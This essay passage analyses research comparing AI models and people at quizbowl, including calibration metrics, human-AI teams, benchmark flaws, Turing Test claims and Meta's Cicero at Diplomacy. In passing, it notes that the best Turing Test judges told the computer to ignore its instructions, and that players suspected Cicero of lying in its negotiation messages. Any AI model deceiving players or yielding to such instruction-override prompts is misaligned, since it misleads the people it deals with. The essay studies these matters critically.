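A language model first turns the text of each question, together with the answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page, into a list of numbers. From these, CAIMIRA calculates how difficult the question is on each skill and how relevant each skill is to it. The relevances add up to one. If *s* is an answerer's list of skills, *d* the question's difficulties and *r* its relevances, the chance of a correct answer is

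*p* = σ(Σₖ *r*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *d*ₖ)).

One question asks for the shapes in Blaise Pascal's theorem about figures inscribed in conic sections (the answer is hexagons). CAIMIRA gives it a relevance of 0.75 to what the paper calls abductive recall, working out what an indirect description refers to, and 0.25 to science. To use invented skill gaps, suppose a player's skill is 1.2 above the question's difficulty on abductive recall and 0.2 below it on science. The weighted sum is 0.85, which gives a 70% chance of being right. A model that is 3.3 below on abductive recall and 1.1 above on science has a sum of −2.2 and a 10% chance. These chances match the paper's estimates for trivia players and GPT-4 Turbo.

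The program adjusts the skills, and the rules that turn text into difficulty and relevance, until they best predict who got which question right. Because difficulty and relevance come from the text, it can also predict results on questions that nobody has answered yet. The group chose five skills because adding more hardly improved the predictions. They named the skills afterwards by checking which features, such as topic or the number of names mentioned, were associated with each one.

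The data came from over 300,000 responses by 155 quizbowl players and about 70 AI systems. Each of the 3,042 test items was the opening of a quizbowl question, up to a certain clue. Since most players answered only a few dozen questions, the group also combined players into artificial teams of 5, 10 and 15, which answered by majority vote.

People did best on questions that describe something without naming anything closely connected to it. One of the hardest says only that Homer claimed this place never has storms and is bound in aether (Mount Olympus). Large models did best on history and events, where a question might ask who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. But the newest model in the study had already closed much of the gap:

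| Answerer | All questions | Hardest abductive questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Single player | 84.2% | 76.2% |
| Team of 15 players | 90.6% | 85.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, humans outperform AI at abductive reasoning. They did outperform GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4o matched single players even on the hardest questions, and only artificial teams of human players stayed ahead. In an earlier abstract, *Do great minds think alike?* reported that people beat most systems except GPT-3, so this comparison also became outdated quickly.

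The scores may be too high for both the models and the humans. The questions had been public since 2011, and Gor and colleagues warn that the models may have seen them in training. Players answered only when they chose to buzz, while the models had to answer every item. The group filled in some of the missing answers by assuming that a player who was right after two clues would also have been right after three, and that one who was wrong after three would have been wrong after two. These assumptions don't show how a player who buzzed correctly on the third clue would have answered after the first. Most of the hardest abductive items have a single clue, so the human scores on those items depend heavily on players who felt sure enough to interrupt, which may make the scores too high.

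### GRACE

GRACE tested calibration directly. Six writers and ten editors produced 243 new pyramidal questions, using a tool that showed GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence. The group then held three competitions with 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. People played a model in 55 of the 93 matches, and human teams played each other in the other 38.

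The answer to one question was Van Gogh's self-portraits. GPT-4o interrupted during the second sentence with "Rodin statues" and lost five points, while a human team waited, answered correctly and earned ten.

The questions were hard for the models. GPT-4 got 30.6% right after 60% of the clues and 52.2% after all of them, and GPT-4o did about the same. To measure human accuracy, the group asked fifteen players to answer 35 to 40 questions each, writing down a guess after every clue. Players outside the top quarter were less accurate than the best models for most of each question.

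The models were worse at deciding when to buzz. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams did. The top quarter of human teams had a rate of correct buzzes that peaked at more than twice the best model's. Ordinary teams had a much smaller advantage. But in every subject, GPT-4o's ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes was slightly better than the human ratio, while GPT-4's was worse. As in EfficientQA, the result depends heavily on which people play. Sung and colleagues note that strong humans substantially outperformed the top models but that not all humans did.

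They conclude that people are less accurate than models but better calibrated. Part of their argument is that even the weaker human teams buzzed better than more accurate models. However, the accuracy figures come from individuals and the buzzing figures from teams, whose members can pool what they know. A better comparison uses only the fifteen individual players. When their current guess was right, they were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, compared with less than 45% for the models. When it was wrong, they were typically less likely to buzz than the models. This is stronger evidence about calibration because it separates accuracy from the ability to judge whether a guess is right, though fifteen people is a small sample.

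The players noticed this too. Several called GPT-4 "too aggressive", and one said that the models knew a lot but were bad at judging how well they knew it. Some of the models' wrong answers were ones no person gave. When the correct answer was Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The models did best when a clue contained a name closely tied to the answer, such as the neighborhood of Midwood when the answer was Brooklyn. They struggled with descriptions, and this pattern fits the CAIMIRA results.

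### How CalScore works

To compare models with one another, the group devised CalScore, an error rate from 0 to 1 on which lower is better. After each clue *t*, let *g_t* be 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, *c_t* the model's confidence, and *h_t* the share of people who have already answered correctly. For each question,

CalScore = 1 − *r*(average of (1 − *h_t*)*g_t* *c_t*).

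The function *r* converts an average between −1 and 1 into a number between 0 and 1:

*r*(*x*) = (σ(*x*) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)).

The factor (1 − *h_t*) gives more weight to early clues. The reasoning is that a confident wrong answer is more dangerous when people don't know the right one and can't correct it. Leaving that factor out gives the unadjusted error. Here is an invented question with four clues:

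| Clue | *g* | *c* | *h* | *g* × *c* | (1 − *h*) × *g* × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.70 | +0.35 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.90 | +0.18 |
| Average | | | | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The unadjusted error is 0.473 and CalScore is 0.609. The model's answers and confidence are the same in both cases, and only the human weighting has changed. (The paper gives two definitions of *h_t*. The other one divides the correct buzzes so far by all buzzes so far, so if two teams out of ten have buzzed and both were right, it gives 1 instead of 0.2.)

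All six models the group scored had a higher error with the human weighting than without it. Sung and colleagues take this as a sign that CalScore detects cases where models do worse than people. But the increase alone doesn't show that a model is badly calibrated. On the question above, even the error of a model that was certain and correct after every clue would rise from 0 to 0.16, because the weighting reduces its credit for later clues.

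CalScore also mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time has an unadjusted error of 0.5, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has an error of about 0.13. Both are perfectly calibrated, so standard calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy, would be zero for each.

CalScore can reward overconfidence. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on a single clue that no person has answered yet, its expected error is 0.44 when it reports 60% confidence and 0.40 when it reports 100%. Under the Brier score, an older measure based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, the expected error rises from 0.24 to 0.40. The choice of measure affected which model ranked higher when models stated their confidence in words. CalScore put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-4o, while the Brier score and standard calibration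 error both put GPT-4o ahead.

Sung and colleagues describe CalScore as a baseline that doesn't capture every kind of miscalibration, and they report the standard measures beside it. These problems don't affect the comparison with people, because it is based on buzzing and nobody calculated a CalScore for the human players.

### Was GRACE fair to the models?

The instructions to GRACE's writers are a more serious problem for that comparison. Writers were supposed to write questions that GPT-3.5 would get wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence. They were also encouraged to use clues that drew confident wrong guesses, and asked to keep GPT-3.5's confidence in correct answers low until the last two sentences. The main finding was that the newer models were too confident when wrong and not confident enough when right, but the writers had selected the questions for that same pattern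 in an older model from the same company.

The group answers that the questions are meant to challenge models while staying clear to people, so that errors reflect the models' own limits. Editors checked every clue, and players could expose bad questions during the live matches. This is a good defense of the questions, and it is informative that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake as GPT-3.5. But neither point shows how large the gap between people and models would be on questions that weren't written to produce one. The University of Maryland project page summarizes GRACE as showing that computers "have a long way to go before they're well-calibrated", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

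The models' buzzers raise a similar concern. The group chose the buzzing threshold that gave the models the best chance of beating an average player to the answer on ordinary questions from a 2023 event. The GPT models buzzed when the probability they assigned to the words of their answer exceeded about 97%. A threshold that works on ordinary questions will be too low for questions designed to provoke confident mistakes, and the program, unlike a human team, can't become more cautious after losing points early.

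A stricter threshold would have prevented some wrong buzzes but also some correct ones, and the models already buzzed less often than people when they were right. If the figures from the fifteen players are representative, no single threshold could have matched people on both counts. The poor buzzing was therefore at least partly due to the models' confidence, which was a worse guide than people's to whether an answer was right.

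These results are from models that OpenAI has since replaced. GRACE used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Carroll reported that by May 2026 computers were catching up even on adversarial questions.

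## What he concedes and what he still disputes, 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Boyd-Graber told Carroll that computers now have better raw accuracy at answering questions than people, by which he meant "humans who are good at this". As a rough measure, Carroll reports that on quizbowl questions from one of the group's recent studies, the computer got 70% right and the humans about 55%.

He still denies that accuracy is enough to decide whether a human or an AI is better. In Carroll's example, a human and an AI both answer Persepolis when asked for the Persian capital under the ruler who defeated the Median Empire. Both are wrong, but the human is 25% sure and the AI is 75% sure. A test that measures only accuracy gives both zero. The Brier score, which penalizes confidence in a wrong answer, gives the human an error of 0.06 and the AI an error of 0.56.

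The concession also seems to be limited to written questions. *AUDITA* (Kabir and Kurdydyk, 2026), which Boyd-Graber coauthored, collects trivia questions that people can answer only by listening to a recording. People averaged 32.13%, while the best audio models stayed below 8.86%.

### Playing alongside the machines

With the contest over accuracy largely decided, Boyd-Graber began putting people and computers on the same team. Maryland Today reports that his group ran QANTA 2025, a "human-computer cooperative AI tournament", in June 2025 and planned another for early 2026. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) analyzed 24 online and in-person matches in this format. The players were 23 experienced trivia competitors in nine teams, and 16 AI agents built by outside entrants. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which newer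 models have since replaced.

Before each round, every team drafted two agents, knowing them only by nicknames such as "Magicarp". Anyone on the team, human or AI, could buzz on the opening question. As in any quizbowl match, a wrong interruption locked the whole team out of that question, so the humans could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicolored top hat. An agent buzzed with 90% confidence and answered "Willy Wonka". The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

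The humans were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and the agents on 29.4%. Gor and colleagues take this as a sign of better human calibration, but a player who waits for easier clues will also make fewer mistakes. Muting also complicates the comparison because it probably removed some of the worst agents' later buzzes from the count.

An agent that is right 70.6% of the time gains about 5.6 points per buzz, but it can still hurt its team because each buzz uses up the team's only chance to answer. Leaving the opponents aside, a team does better with the agent muted if its humans would have answered more than 56% of those questions correctly by waiting. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have with them always on, although the researchers had to estimate the always-on scores.

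The timing was poor. By the researchers' estimate, 73% of mutes came too late, 9% at the best moment and 18% too early. The early ones were early by 9.8 questions on average. (The paper also says that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit. Even if the late ones had been barely late, the average could be at most 1.8 questions early.)

### When people took the advice

A team that won the opening question got a three-part bonus. For each part, the humans agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer, confidence and explanation, and then gave a final answer. In one part, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. The humans said nitrogen, one agent said carbon with 93% confidence, and Magicarp said nitrogen with 87%. The team kept nitrogen, which was correct.

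| Whose answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The humans, before seeing any advice | 42.6% |
| One of their two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better agent on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

Gor and colleagues conclude that mixed teams of humans and AI agents beat either side alone. The teams did beat their own humans and the agents they happened to have. But the strongest of the 16 agents answered about 80% of the tournament's questions correctly, so a team may have done little better than that agent would have alone. The question writers had also designed the questions so that each side could make up for the other's weaknesses, which favors teamwork.

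Carroll compares these teams to "centaur" chess, in which people paired with computers were the strongest players for years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Computers playing alone overtook them in the 2010s. The same could happen in trivia, and the agents in this study were already behind the best models when the paper came out.

### Do people trust themselves too little?

Boyd-Graber's summary for Carroll was that the players had too little faith in their own answers and that AI is "banking on trust that it hasn't earned". The paper's main figures don't plainly support the claim about the players. If anything, the players trusted themselves slightly too much. Teams failed to take good advice in 3.7% of the cases where it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.5% of the cases where they had started out right. In a thousand bonus parts, that is about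 14 missed chances and 6 lost correct answers. The paper also reports that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which would put the number of missed chances higher still.

Other results fit his remark better. When both agents agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time, and the late muting suggests they put up with bad buzzers for too long. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice, while weak ones tended to accept bad advice. Maryland Today had reported that the researchers expected people to rely on the AI too much and were surprised by how often skilled players stuck to their own answers and were right.

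Teams had their highest error rate when the humans were wrong and one agent agreed with them. In those cases, they rejected the other agent's correct answer 60.7% of the time, according to the final paper's abstract and results (its introduction gives 57.6%). Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

Sticking with a shared answer may sometimes be sensible play. Suppose the humans and the agents make their mistakes independently, at the rates in the table. Take the cases where the humans and one agent agree against the other agent, and one of the two answers is right. The odds that the shared answer is right are 0.426 to 0.574*q*, where *q* is the chance that two wrong answers match. If *q* is 0.2, the shared answer is right in 79% of these cases, and keeping it is the better choice whenever *q* is below 0.74. The 60.7% comes only from cases where the shared answer was wrong. To show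 bias, the researchers would also need to know how often teams should have stuck with a shared answer.

The evidence that the agents hadn't earned trust is stronger. When teams chose an answer by the agents' stated confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time, although they rarely used this method. Explanations were more useful if people read them carefully. Answers were more often correct when their explanations showed an understanding of the question, but players were drawn to explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question's. Only one feature, pointing to specific evidence in the question, ranked highly both for predicting correct answers and for persuading players.

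QANTA 2026, a later challenge held with a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, added images to the questions. Das and Provath (2026) describe the entry with the highest overall score in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*. Its buzzing agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, was supposed to buzz only when it was at least 90% confident. It buzzed on 94.2% of questions and was right on 72.5% of those, so it was badly overconfident even though the entry was built around calibration.

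The challenge also measured how often a human captain accepted an agent's advice. Das and Provath found that long or hedged answers put people off, so they made the answers short and direct while still reporting a confidence figure. Rewarding acceptance therefore risks encouraging builders to remove hedging that would have warned a captain to be careful.

### Multiple-choice tests

Developers often compare language models on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. Boyd-Graber's recent work with Nishant Balepur and others extends his older complaints about how questions are written and scored to these tests.

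*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw. It searches the web for the exact question, since a model may have memorized it. It checks the wording against 19 rules educators use, such as having only one correct answer. It also looks for shortcuts that let a model answer without reading the question.

For the shortcut check, three models receive only the answer options, pick one and guess what the question was. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The tool counts a shortcut only if the models answer correctly but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone,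 but the tool found shortcuts in only 6%, so earlier critics who treated every such success as a flaw had overstated the problem.

The tool flagged writing errors far more often. It found at least two in every question it checked from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Across twelve tests, models averaged 75% on questions with two or more errors and 83% on the rest. Attempts to repair a test can also add errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular exam-style test, has a question about the change in an element's atomic number. The official answer is "zero", but one of the options marked wrong is "does not change", which means the same thing.

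These errors had a modest effect on rankings. When the group dropped the badly written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. But each model moved one place in the same direction when the group dropped the same number of questions at random. Removing questions that were online or had shortcuts didn't change the order. The tool also makes many mistakes. Its best method for finding questions online agreed with human checkers 71% of the time, compared with 54% for flagging every question.

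### Changing the scoring

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026), another paper Boyd-Graber co-wrote, keeps the questions but changes the scoring. It tests 31 models under six scoring schemes from education. Under negative marking, a model may abstain for zero points, and it loses 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for a wrong answer to a question with *n* options, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. Under elimination, which has two versions, the model rules out wrong options. Under "answer until correct", it can keep trying but earns less credit with each extra attempt.

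Confidence-based marking is the closest to Boyd-Graber's idea of a fair test. The model answers and chooses a confidence level:

| Confidence | If right | If wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | Below 2/3 |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | Between 2/3 and 4/5 |
| High | +3 | −6 | Above 4/5 |

The last column comes from comparing the average scores, which are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6 when the chance of being right is *p*. A sixth scheme requires a probability for every option.

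The next table compares each scheme's ranking with the ordinary ranking on ARC, a set of school science questions. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order.

| Change to the test | Agreement with ordinary ranking |
|---|---|
| Rewording the instructions | 0.93 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Probability for every option | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
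| Elimination, either version | 0.80 |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking, the two schemes most like a quizbowl buzzer, changed the models' ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. This is a problem for the view that penalizing wrong answers will reveal a different winner. One explanation is that models rarely abstained on the easier tests. If no model ever abstains, negative marking ranks them exactly as accuracy does, even if some are much worse at judging what they know.

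The larger shifts in rank also need careful interpretation, because 17 of the 31 models scored between 96.3% and 98.1% on ARC under ordinary scoring, so a small change could move a model many places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from a tie for first to 18th under elimination. Llama 3.1 70B, which had answered 88.5% correctly, scored exactly zero when it had to give probabilities. This looks more like a failure to follow the answer format than poor calibration. Still, "answer until correct" matched users' preferences on the voting site LLM Arena better than ordinary scoring did, so it seems to measure something people notice.

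### How often models decline to answer

*Check The Scoreboard* also reports how often each model abstained under negative marking. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, six of the eight models that abstained least were OpenAI's GPT models. Command-R+, a weaker model from Cohere, abstained more than any other model on all three tests in the paper. Models generally abstained more on SuperGPQA than on the easier tests, so their abstentions partly reflected how hard the questions were.

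A model that abstains often may still abstain on the wrong questions. Command-R+ answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly under ordinary scoring. At that accuracy, it would have scored about 0.85 out of 1 under negative marking if it had answered every question (assuming four options per question). It scored 0.82, so abstaining seems to have lowered its score.

Boyd-Graber's broad description of AI as overconfident doesn't fit every model equally well, since some err toward caution. But the newest models in the study date from December 2025, and no people took the tests, so the results can't show whether trivia experts still judge their own knowledge better than the best models of late 2026.

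### Has a computer passed the Turing Test?

In his draft textbook, Boyd-Graber writes that nobody has yet held a real Turing Test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by asking questions. He requires a skilled interrogator, a conversation that can cover any subject, and participants who know they are playing the game.

He uses these conditions to reject several famous claims. Psychiatrists couldn't tell PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, from real patients, but medical ethics kept them from asking probing questions. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest, barred its judges from asking trick questions. Google Duplex, which phoned restaurants to make bookings, fooled workers who didn't know they were judging anything.

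Jones and Bergen (2025) offer a much stronger challenge in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which the draft chapter doesn't discuss. They recruited 284 students and online workers. Each interrogator messaged a person and a computer at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when it was told to act like a shy, slangy 19-year-old, and 36% of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so most of them weren't guessing at random.

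This experiment meets two of Boyd-Graber's conditions, since everyone knew the game and could ask about anything. But the interrogators weren't experts. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4.5 also had instructions, as part of its persona, not to show wide knowledge, which helped it avoid the kind of questioning Boyd-Graber has in mind. The median game had eight messages, whereas his textbook cites an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber involving a hypothetical test of about 300 turns.

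Whether that disqualifies the result depends on who should ask the questions. Jones and Bergen point out that Turing didn't specify laypeople or experts. They also found that people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were no better at spotting them, which casts some doubt on the idea that experts would do well. But someone can know about chatbots without being a good interrogator, and the most accurate judges were those who tried strange remarks or told the computer to ignore its instructions. A computer has passed a Turing Test with ordinary judges, so Boyd-Graber's claim holds only for the harder version he defines. Jones and Bergen leave a test with expert judges to future work.

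### Winning at Diplomacy without persuading people

Boyd-Graber makes a similar argument about Cicero, Meta's program for the board game *Diplomacy*. Seven players negotiate in private and promise each other support, then reveal their moves, which often break those promises. When Cicero did well in an online league in 2022, news reports said it had mastered the game and could pass as human. Boyd-Graber objects that nobody had told its opponents a machine might be playing. He compares the claim of mastery to praising a baseball robot that hits home runs but can't catch.

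*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024), a study from Boyd-Graber's group, tested Cicero against people who knew it was in the game. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. In each of the seven countries' roles, Cicero still controlled more territory on average than humans did.

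To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players for their planned moves before any negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the other player then made a suggested move that hadn't been in the plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9%. In games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained only about 0.2 territories, compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

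The study gives good evidence that Cicero won through tactics. The evidence that it argued badly is weaker, because players became good at recognizing Cicero and may have ignored its suggestions for that reason. They suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people, even though the researchers' software found that Cicero broke its promises less often than people did. Telling players about the machine met one of Boyd-Graber's conditions for a fair Turing Test, but it made persuasion harder to measure. A fairer comparison would have people judge the same proposals without knowing who wrote them.
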